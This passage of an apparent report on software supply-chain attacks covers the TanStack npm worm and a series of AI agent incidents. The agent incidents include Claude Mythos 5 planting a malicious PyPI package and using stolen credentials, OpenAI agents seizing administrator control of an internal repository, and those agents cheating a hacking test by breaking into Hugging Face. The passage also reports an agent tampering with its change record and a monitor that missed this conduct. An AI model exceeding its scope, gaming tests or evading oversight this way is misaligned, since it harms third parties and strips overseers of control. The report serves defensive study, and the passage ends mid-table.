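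Bashi is one small company, and Manji both ran the agents and studied them. Still, his findings cast doubt on the larger studies. Chung and Hassan identified agents mainly by GitHub's label for automated accounts and by account names, so they would have counted the agents' approvals from Manji's account as human. Their total of 54 merges by automated accounts may understate how often agents were in charge. Because they shared an administrator's login, Bashi's agents also exercised control-plane authority that Barnes and colleagues had not found in any vendor's documentation.

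### How much approval people can give

Manji notes that Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, human review of them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, says that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges and that several specialised agents review each pull request. People still review regulated or critical code. Agents can approve other changes, and people check a risk-weighted sample of those approvals. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* likewise calls for "human review where it matters", including expert review of security-sensitive code.

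Other companies can now adopt similar arrangements more easily, because since September 2026 GitHub has allowed approvals from its own AI reviewer to count towards the number a project requires.

There is a good case for delegating some of this work to AI agents. People at Cline overlooked a serious warning for 39 days and then revoked the wrong token. An agent that read security reports as they arrived might have flagged the warning sooner, though a simple script that tested the old token would have caught the second mistake. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. He also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests and whose downtime from faulty changes has fallen by 35%. These figures come from companies with an interest in the method, and Intercom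 may have improved for other reasons.

Producing more code with AI does not necessarily make it more reliable. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how a software company used AI to raise its merges on peak weekdays from about 30 to 74. Incidents rose roughly in proportion, so each change was about as risky as before. AI reviewers also may not fully replace human ones. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute this partly to unhelpful comments from the AI reviewers, but projects may also have left their weaker submissions to AI.

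Human reviewers may also rely on AI. One of Bashi's engineers told Manji that review agents read the code and drafted the comments, while the engineer checked their findings and usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line." Approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". The engineer also approved two pull requests on a condition that nobody had yet met. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged.

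This looks like approval becoming routine, but there is little evidence of fatigue. Chung and Hassan point out that GitHub's records don't distinguish a thirty-second glance from a careful review. The trend is also mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' changes faster than human ones in every month studied, but that the share of projects merging all of their agents' changes without review fell steadily.

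For ordinary bugs, the benefits of delegating approvals can outweigh an occasional bad approval, because developers can usually fix the mistake in the next release. But one mistaken change to keys, accounts or approval rules may take away their power to make the next release. If people checked a random 5% of automated approvals, a single harmful change would have a 95% chance of escaping review. Checking riskier changes more often helps only if the system classifies the harmful change as risky.

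It would therefore make sense for people to review every change to the control plane, even if agents handle most other changes. If one in fourteen of Anthropic's daily changes touched the pipeline, as in Ghaleb's sample, spending ten minutes on each would take about 45 reviewers, instead of the 625 needed to review all changes. Anthropic's actual share may be quite different, but the work would at least be feasible.

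Such a rule also has to cover what agents can get other agents to do. Anthropic had an agent that investigated failures. It could read logs, write documents and post messages, but could not change code or deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, Clinton writes, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix, though nobody had told it to ask. A human review stopped the change.

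## TanStack and the worm that published with valid credentials (2026)

Cline lost control of a release because an old npm token still worked. Cline says it afterwards adopted trusted publishing, which avoids storing such a token. TanStack, a family of open-source components for building websites, already used trusted publishing when attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages on May 11, 2026. They did this in less than six minutes, without stealing an npm token. The packages contained a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) known as Mini Shai-Hulud. By the end of the day, security researchers had found at least 170 affected packages, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). A criminal group called TeamPCP took credit.

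### How a stranger's code reached the release workflow

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), by Tanner Linsley, traces the attack to a workflow that measured how proposed changes would affect the size of the software. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs a newcomer's code. This workflow used a trigger that skips the approval, and it built the newcomer's code to measure the effect on size.

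At 10:49 UTC on May 11, the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build", and 22 minutes later added malicious code to it. The workflow ran the code, which put altered components into the GitHub cache that TanStack's release workflow also used. Khan had described the same route at Cline. At 11:31 the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the altered cache remained. The workflow's author had foreseen some of this danger and meant the job to have read-only permissions, but GitHub saves caches with a separate internal credential that those permissions do not restrict.

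Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix. That started the release workflow, which loaded the altered components and ran them.

Under trusted publishing, GitHub issues the workflow a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow, and npm grants permission to publish based on that token. The malware read the token from the memory of the program running the workflow, then sent its packages straight to npm. TanStack's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malware did not depend on that step. The first malicious versions appeared at 19:20:39. A second merge had started another run, which published one more version of each package at 19:26:14.

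Trusted publishing had removed the token that a thief could keep for weeks, but it still let any code inside the release workflow publish. Linsley points out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases.

### Half an hour to the first public report

According to the timeline in TanStack's postmortem, an outside researcher posted a detailed analysis at about 19:50 and alerted npm. That was 29 minutes after the first malicious release and 24 after the second. The postmortem's summary gives the time as "within 20 minutes", and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives roughly the same figure. Snyk writes that automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. Even if that is true, TanStack had no alerts of its own, and an alert in a security company's scanner does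 not help until someone blocks the package or tells its maintainers.

The maintainers began responding at about 20:00. Ten minutes later, one of them removed everyone else's permission to change the code, in case a colleague's machine was infected. At about 21:00 they started marking the bad versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not block installation. By 21:30 they had emptied the caches and repaired the workflow.

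Removing the packages took longer. npm does not let publishers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, because those packages could break without warning. This rule applied to nearly all of the malicious versions, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove them. The postmortem gives no exact time for the removal, only "hours of delay" during which people could still install the malware.

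Linsley considers the failed tests lucky. If the malware had not broken them, the workflow would have published cleaner-looking packages itself, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Even so, half an hour is very short compared with how long the Orion backdoor went unnoticed. The packages were public, and the malware was easy to spot by comparing versions. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found that one infected package had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes.

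Nobody has published a count of affected machines. The most popular package normally has 12.7 million downloads a week, or about 1,260 a minute, but many of those are of older, safe versions.

### How each victim's publishing rights carried the worm on

When someone installed an infected package, npm ran the malware automatically. It searched more than 100 locations for credentials, including those for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If it found an npm token that could publish without a second factor, it looked up the packages the token's owner maintained in the registry. It then downloaded each package, added itself, raised the version number and published the result. On a build server, it could instead use the workflow's short-lived identity, as it had at TanStack.

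One infected developer could therefore expose the users of every package that developer maintained, and some of those users had packages of their own. The worm reached more than 40 packages from the automation company UiPath, several from the AI company Mistral and a collection of aviation data. Snyk's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Compromise May 2026* lists 172 packages, only 42 of them from TanStack. The spread was not entirely automatic, because the attackers had chosen at least one target in advance. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), an analysis of what appears to be the worm's source code, found one project's workflow written into it as a target.

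This worm used maintainers' credentials to move between publishers, whereas NotPetya used administrators' credentials to move between machines inside a company. At each step, the worm gained the authority to release more software. It did not need AI for that, but it followed fixed rules, and a token that required a second factor would have stopped it. An AI agent that found such a token might try to persuade the maintainer to approve the release, much as AISI's agent tried to persuade a maintainer to accept its code.

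Uninstalling the package did not remove the worm. It changed project settings so that it would run again whenever someone opened the folder in the code editor VS Code or started a Claude Code session. It could also push these settings into the victim's repositories. A developer or AI agent that opened an infected copy could then run the worm without installing anything. If the agent held release credentials, the worm could steal those too.

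GitHub, which also owns npm, has since closed parts of this route. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing caches that other workflows use. Version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default. Projects can also turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version until someone approves it with a second factor. This separates the power to build a release from the power to publish it, unless an agent approves the release using a maintainer's account, as happened at Bashi.

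These changes did not end such attacks. On August 4, attackers took over the account behind keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of npm packages, and released a similar worm. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that it spread to more than 440 packages, again through installation scripts and stolen npm tokens. Staged publishing would have blocked the tokens, but only for projects that had turned it on.

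### Valid attestations for malicious packages

StepSecurity had noticed the unauthorised Cline release partly because it lacked a provenance attestation, but TanStack's malicious packages had attestations with genuine signatures and the correct repository, workflow and branch. The attestations were accurate because the malware had published the packages from inside that workflow.

Kurmi and Snyk both described the attestations as meeting Build Level 3 of the SLSA framework. SLSA disagrees. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, which requires a project to build on a hosted platform that authenticates the record. This stops an outsider from uploading an impostor package and passing it off as a product of TanStack's repository. It does not require the platform to keep one build from interfering with another. Level 3 does, and the attack broke three of its rules:

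| What Level 3 requires | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| A build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses | The size-measuring workflow altered the release workflow's cache |
| A build cannot reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs attestations | The malware took the workflow's identity token from memory and signed with it |
| A build cannot influence the environment of a later one | The altered components ran in a release build nearly eight hours later |

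A Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack by blocking the poisoned cache. But developers on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Snyk also recommends configuring npm to accept releases only from a named workflow and branch. This is sensible in general, but it could not have stopped the malicious versions here, because the malware ran in TanStack's release workflow on its main branch. For the same reason, a customer who checked that each package came from the expected builder would have accepted all 84.

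SLSA suggests checking how each run ended. Both runs that published malicious packages finished with the status "failure", and an alert on any release from a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker would avoid this alert by leaving the tests intact. Independent rebuilding is harder to evade and, as with Orion, would probably have exposed the change.

No attestation can show that code is harmless. In the August attack, the first malicious version of keyv also passed its SLSA check. According to Marinho, the project's legitimate workflow had built code that was already malicious. Isolating the builds would not have helped, and an independent rebuild would have reproduced the malware. SLSA recommends that customers also demand evidence about the source, such as who wrote a change and whether the required reviews took place. This makes an attack harder,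 but Jia Tan could have supplied accurate evidence of authorship for the XZ backdoor.

### A penalty for revoking a stolen token

Within hours of the attack, researchers warned that the malware might delete a victim's files if the victim revoked a stolen token. Datadog's analysis of the malware's source code confirmed that it could. Someone had published the code on GitHub on May 12, and Datadog obtained a copy before GitHub removed it.

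In certain cases, the worm installed a monitor on the victim's machine that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor ran a command that by default deleted the user's home directory, where personal files and most work are stored. The monitor shut itself down after 24 hours. The worm attached a message to the stolen data stating the threat: "IfYouRevokeThisTokenItWillWipeTheComputerOfTheOwner".

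The worm installed this monitor only when it had failed to send stolen data to the attackers' own server, was uploading the data to GitHub instead, and had a token whose owner belonged to no GitHub organisation. Akamai, a security company, cautions that the published code may differ from the code used against TanStack, although Snyk describes the same monitor in its analysis of the TanStack malware. Datadog's evidence comes from reading the code, so it shows what the monitor would do but not whether anyone lost files to it.

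The usual response to a stolen credential is to revoke it at once. TanStack's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told victims to replace all exposed credentials "immediately". On a machine with the monitor, that advice could have set off the deletion. Marinho, writing about the August worm, which carried a similar monitor, recommends this order:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on.
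2. Copy the monitor's files and other evidence.
3. Remove the monitor and everything else the worm installed.
4. Revoke the credentials, starting with the npm token, which the worm needs in order to spread.

Disconnecting is safe because the monitor acts only when GitHub rejects the token, and a disconnected machine gets no response from GitHub. Marinho would rebuild build servers and any other machine known to have run the worm rather than rely on a clean-up. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also advises isolating the machine first and considering a return to a known good state.

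During the delay, the attackers can keep using their own copies of the credentials. For one laptop this may mean a few extra minutes. A company with hundreds of infected machines would have to choose between leaving the tokens active while staff went from one machine to the next and revoking them all at once, which would put the files at risk. Since June, GitHub has let companies revoke all of an employee's GitHub credentials instantly, which would stop the thieves sooner but trigger any monitor that was still online. The choice is much easier for a company with good backups, because it can revoke first and restore its employees' files afterward.

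This was a weak deterrent. It threatened one user's files, lasted a day and failed if someone unplugged the network cable. But the worm shows that software can make its own removal harmful, which would amount to lock-in if the harm were great enough. A stronger version could delete files when it lost contact with its controller, so that disconnecting the machine would trigger it. The owner would then have to cut the power and examine the disk from another machine. In the August worm, the attackers supplied the command and could change it remotely, so defenders could not know what revocation would do. An AI system that controlled an update pipeline could install such a monitor on every machine it served, and people might hesitate to revoke its keys even if they still had the power to.

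### The credential Grafana Labs missed

Malicious code ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, at 19:21 on May 11, within about a minute of the first release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) explains that the company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one.

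On May 14, an intruder used a leaked company bot account to make a malicious change to Grafana's code, and later that day began copying its repositories. Grafana learned of the intrusion on May 16, from a ransom demand published the night before, and refused to pay. By the end of May 17, six days after the infection, it had replaced or suspended the last exposed credentials. It then froze non-critical code changes and spent weeks checking its repositories. Mandiant, an outside security company, found no sign of tampering in the code that Grafana delivers to users.

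TanStack's maintainers had dealt with the malicious packages long before May 14. It took half an hour to notice the packages, but the access gained through them stayed hidden at Grafana for almost five days. It might have stayed hidden longer if the intruder had not asked for money.

### Why OpenAI planned to wait thirty days

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on May 13, reports that the worm infected two employees' devices. From there the attackers got into some of the company's source code repositories and stole a limited amount of credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products. A signing certificate links a signing key to a named publisher, so someone with the key could make malware look like an OpenAI app. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this.

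After an earlier attack, OpenAI had started rolling out a cooldown on new packages, but these two devices did not have it yet. The company said the new settings would have prevented the infection.

OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced the exposed credentials and began signing its apps with new certificates. It scheduled full revocation of the old macOS certificate for June 12. Revoking it could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including OpenAI's genuine apps. The thirty-day delay gave users time to get newly signed versions, which the apps could fetch through their built-in updaters. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

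Leaving a possibly stolen certificate valid for a month would normally be reckless, but OpenAI could do it because Apple makes a second check, called notarisation. Before releasing a Mac app outside Apple's store, a developer sends it to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues a record of approval. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app without that record, even if its signature is valid. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarising software signed with the old certificate. A thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT app but could not get it notarised, while apps that Apple had already approved kept working.

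OpenAI also reviewed everything previously notarised under its name and found nothing unexpected. Some risk remained because users can override the block on an app that is not notarised. The company promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

In 2008, Fedora could authenticate its new key only with the suspect one, but OpenAI had help from Apple, which could block new software signed with the old certificate without disabling existing software. The attackers could not remove this protection from inside OpenAI's pipeline because Apple controlled it.

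## AI agents that uploaded packages to PyPI and RubyGems (2026)

The TanStack attackers published under the name of a trusted project. In 2026, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were running internally got publishing access more simply, by opening their own accounts without being asked to. One agent put a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Others put more than 2,000 packages on RubyGems, the equivalent registry for Ruby. The registries removed the packages quickly, but nobody connected them with an AI company until much later.

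### A malicious package from a hacking test

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by giving them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompt did not say where the model could look for the text. But the practice machines could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

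On the practice network, the model found a fictional company's onboarding instructions, which told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Anyone can register an unused name there, so the model decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, presumably with a simulated registry.

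The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It looked for a free phone service, then tried and failed to find money, including cryptocurrency, for a paid one. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It had settled on the plan within its first 70 actions and published the package after about 1,400.

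Fifteen real systems installed the package and ran its code. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic wrote that all fifteen probably belonged to security companies that install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which had no prior information about the company and used them to get into its live database.

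The model could publish only under a package name that nobody else was using, so no existing user would have received its code as an update. By contrast, the people who attacked Cline and TanStack could reach everyone who already relied on that software.

### Under an hour on PyPI, weeks inside Anthropic

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package less than an hour after it appeared. The attack continued until the model's session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

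Anthropic did not learn what its model had done until much later. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and by July 24 it had found the PyPI upload and break-ins by two other models. On July 27 it tried to contact the three affected organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

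Anthropic does not give the date of the upload, but the earliest of these three incidents was in April, so the company may have gone as long as sixteen weeks without knowing about the PyPI attack, although it had a record of every action the model took. It acknowledged that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The July search missed a January incident in which an early version of another model broke into a third party's systems. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

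### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic had told the model that there was no internet access, and the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Early on, the model recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

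By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the model's account of its beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence in ways that justified its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% in the original run.

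Anthropic also ran resampling experiments. Its researchers went back to a chosen point in the record, edited what the model saw there, let it continue, and counted how often it still took the harmful step. They repeated this with different edits to find out what would have changed its behaviour:

- Just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time.
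- When they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it instead.
- A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it worked only 40% of the time.

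The last result suggests that written instructions are an unreliable way to restrain an agent with pipeline permissions. Manji relied on them for most of his corrections at Bashi. The model obeyed a clear rule, but a few turns of its own work were often enough to make it stop following the rule.

These experiments have limits. The edited records may not reproduce the conditions of a real test, and each rerun began partway through an attack, so the model may have just continued it. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

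Still, the September explanation is better supported than the July one. It does not rely on the model's own account, and it is less flattering to the company that published it. The July explanation was partly right, since the model could not have reached PyPI if the exercise had been properly isolated. But a network fault does not explain why the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

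### How often other models do the same

Anthropic built a simulated exercise to test whether newer models would behave this way. A model could solve it only by going outside its permitted scope. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models.

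These rates are not estimates of how often the models would attack real systems, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task had no legitimate solution. The later models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic still found the harmful actions concerning, since a model may not be able to tell a simulation from the real thing.

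The figures also don't show steady improvement. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer ones. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it thinks one training decision contributed. It had left out exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff found the version trained without them more usable, but Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

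Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, tried to evade oversight or hidden what it had done. The PyPI incident therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI system would try to keep control of updates. It does show that an agent can obtain publishing access and steal credentials just because doing so helps it complete a task.

This finding does not cover the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which an agent using Mythos 5 rewrote the record of its changes. Slight evidence also suggests that the model adjusted its answers to its audience. When researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time if told that its operators would not read the answer.

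A model can also defeat oversight unintentionally. Anthropic ran the record of the attack through an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it also concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic has since built monitors that can halt a run in progress, and they reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

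### The flood of packages on RubyGems

On May 11, 2026, the day of the TanStack attack, the security company Mend flagged more than 120 suspicious new packages on RubyGems. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them. According to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, he then found a weakness that was letting the uploader open accounts in bulk, but the uploader used it to open thousands more before his fix was in place.

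RubyGems closed new registrations on May 12. By the next day the flood had stopped, and the registry had removed more than 500 packages as malicious. It reopened registration on May 16. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout.

Sources disagree on the number of packages. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, count more than 2,000 on May 11 and 12, while Mend reported tens of thousands. The lower figure is better documented, because Kitts and colleagues worked from the packages themselves. Both figures count uploads, not infected users.

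Many of the packages were used to browse the web indirectly through RubyGems. RubyDoc.info, a separate site, ran code in the packages when it built their documentation. Adlam explains in *RubyGems May Attack* that this code collected public information from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth. The results then went back to RubyGems inside new packages.

In May, observers could not work out why anyone would upload the packages. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, maintainers first called it a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a service with traffic. A headline in the newsletter Risky Bulletin, *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, described the registry's staff as the target. Mend concluded, "Someone planned this." Socket considered spam, an experimental worm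 and a test of how easily people could abuse a registry. It also suggested that an automated data collector might be using RubyGems for storage, which turned out to be close to the truth.

The uploads continued after the clean-up in May. Kitts and colleagues found five more packages uploaded on May 26 and 27, and another 83 uploaded on June 18.

### Tracing the packages to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues publicly attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents on September 11, four months after the mass uploads began. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. A tool for detecting AI-written text rated every package the researchers tested as entirely AI-generated.

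This was weak evidence by itself, because anyone can type "oai" into a package name and many programmers use AI to write code. The packages' similarities to the activity of known OpenAI agents were stronger evidence. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents took over a little-used German wiki in May and used it as a message board while they looked up information online. The June packages on RubyGems sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages sought different files, but 1,397 packages mentioned a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents had also used heavily. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

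Ruby Central, the organisation that runs RubyGems, said it could not establish from its own evidence who was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), the company wrote that the agents had gone online through RubyGems for "benign tasks" and to look up public information. OpenAI's investigation was continuing.

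The tasks may well have been benign, since the council pages were public, but the methods were not. The agents opened accounts in bulk, ran code on another organisation's servers without permission and tried to obtain other users' publishing keys. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler".

Less is known about why these agents acted as they did than about why Mythos 5 did. Anthropic published the record of Mythos 5's run, including its reasoning. Kitts and colleagues had only the packages, so they could not tell why the agents had chosen this strategy or whether it had worked. OpenAI has the rest of the record.

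### The attempt to steal publishing keys

The attempt to steal the keys was potentially the most serious part of the incident, because a stolen key could have let an agent publish new versions of software that people already used.

The agents tried to exploit a fault in how RubyGems stored responses to people signing in. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), published on July 22, explains that the fault could give one account's key to someone else for up to an hour. It affected only people who signed in with older software, which accounted for 18% of sign-ins through the command-line tool. Someone with a stolen key could have published new releases but could not have replaced existing ones.

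RubyGems found no evidence that the agents had succeeded. Aaron Patterson, a developer of the Ruby language who examined some of their code, found that it searched for a key and used one already in the package if the search failed. Later uploads by the same code therefore do not prove that it stole a key. Success seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out. The registry's July review found no sign that anyone had misused a leaked key, but it had kept logs only for a recent period.

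The agents tried to exploit the fault on May 12, according to Muncaster, apparently before RubyGems knew about it. RubyGems fixed it on July 9, after someone discovered it independently. For those 58 days, packages that the agents had uploaded contained a written record of the method. RubyGems also revoked all keys of the affected type, which was safer than trying to work out which ones had leaked.

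In November, RubyGems disclosed another fault, since fixed, that might have let anyone with a publishing key run code on the registry itself. Its maintainers found no sign of an attack but could not rule out earlier attempts, again because they had not kept logs for long enough, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026).

### Removing a package without finding its source

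A registry can remove a package without knowing who made it. PyPI needed only to recognise malicious code, and RubyGems could block the accounts it had linked to the flood. But to stop an agent from trying again, someone has to find the company running it, and the registries had only the packages and the accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI had records of what their agents had been doing, but they either had not searched them or had not told the registries what they found.

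This gap had practical consequences at RubyGems. The registry had dealt with the flood by May 16, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to ask to stop the agents, and a month later they uploaded 83 packages. On July 7, a public malware database entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), listed one of the earlier uploads, oaifetchgemugkejy, as malicious. The package's public name contained the letters "oai", but researchers did not publicly name OpenAI until 66 days later.

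People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never told them about its role. Willison argues that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The public evidence does not settle which, and OpenAI may simply not have searched the relevant records yet. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also kept quiet about the wiki incident for weeks.

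Anthropic came forward voluntarily, but it investigated only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Without that investigation, the PyPI package might have remained anonymous malware that an automatic system deleted within an hour. The security company whose database the model entered would have had little reason to suspect an AI test.

For an agent that did want to keep its access, these delays would matter more than the quick removal of its packages. It could lose every package within an hour and still have weeks to use the credentials it had collected, or to open new accounts, before anyone who could shut it down knew it was responsible.

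## AI agents inside OpenAI's own package repository (2026)

OpenAI had set up its internal package repository partly to keep agents off the internet. Between May and July 2026, the repository was taken over by OpenAI agents other than those that uploaded packages to the public registries PyPI and RubyGems. They turned it into a message board, made themselves its administrators, and went through it to reach the internet and get into Hugging Face's systems.

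### One store for many machines

A company with many machines often runs an internal package repository rather than letting each machine download software from public registries. The first time any machine requests a package, the repository fetches it from the public registry, stores a copy and passes it on. Machines that request it later get the stored copy. OpenAI self-hosted Artifactory, a package repository made by the software company JFrog.

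OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers created for a single run. Many tasks require agents to install software. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report on the incident, the company let sandboxes reach Artifactory so that agents could install packages without contacting public registries directly. This also made installation more reliable.

The repository could reach the internet, because it had to fetch packages, and many sandboxes could reach the repository. A machine that requests a package by name normally installs whatever the repository has stored under that name, so anyone who can replace the stored copy can change the software on every machine that installs it afterwards. Outside researchers caught the malicious TanStack packages within half an hour because those packages were public, but only OpenAI could inspect this repository.

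### From a missing file to an outage

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they did not have to break in. OpenAI describes this login as a "reader" credential in its list of events and does not explain why agents could also use it to store files.

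By May 26, agents had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, and they later shared the technique on the message board. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym became administrators of the repository. They created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that ran their commands on the repository's server. Here and in most later steps, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

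The agents kept this access for nine days. Late on July 4, their heavy use of Artifactory crashed it, and the staff who investigated the next day found the accounts and add-ons. OpenAI took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. It removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

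Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt repository went online, agents were on the internet again. Later that day they set up a second message board, writing messages in folder names. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. The rebuild had removed the agents' accounts and notes but had not changed this model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had also reinforced the model's habit of probing its surroundings for shortcuts.

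### Into Hugging Face

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers.

On July 10, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted the tokens on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

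Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate the incident, counted about 1,200 agents on the second message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the hidden text they needed. They had read online that the test also checks how a model found the text, and kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

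Agents also continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On July 13 they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens, which let them forge an administrator's login, much as the SolarWinds intruders had forged employees' tokens. They left the key material in a part of the repository that anyone on the network could read. On July 19, agents running a different model found it and again gained administrator access. They then took control of the group of machines that ran the repository.

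### Whether the agents altered software

The agents had several opportunities to alter software that other machines would install, and they used at least one:

| Date | Agents' access to the repository | Altered software that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 to June 26 | Could store files | None |
| June 26 to July 5 | Administrators, able to run commands on the server | None, though agents added accounts, repositories and add-ons |
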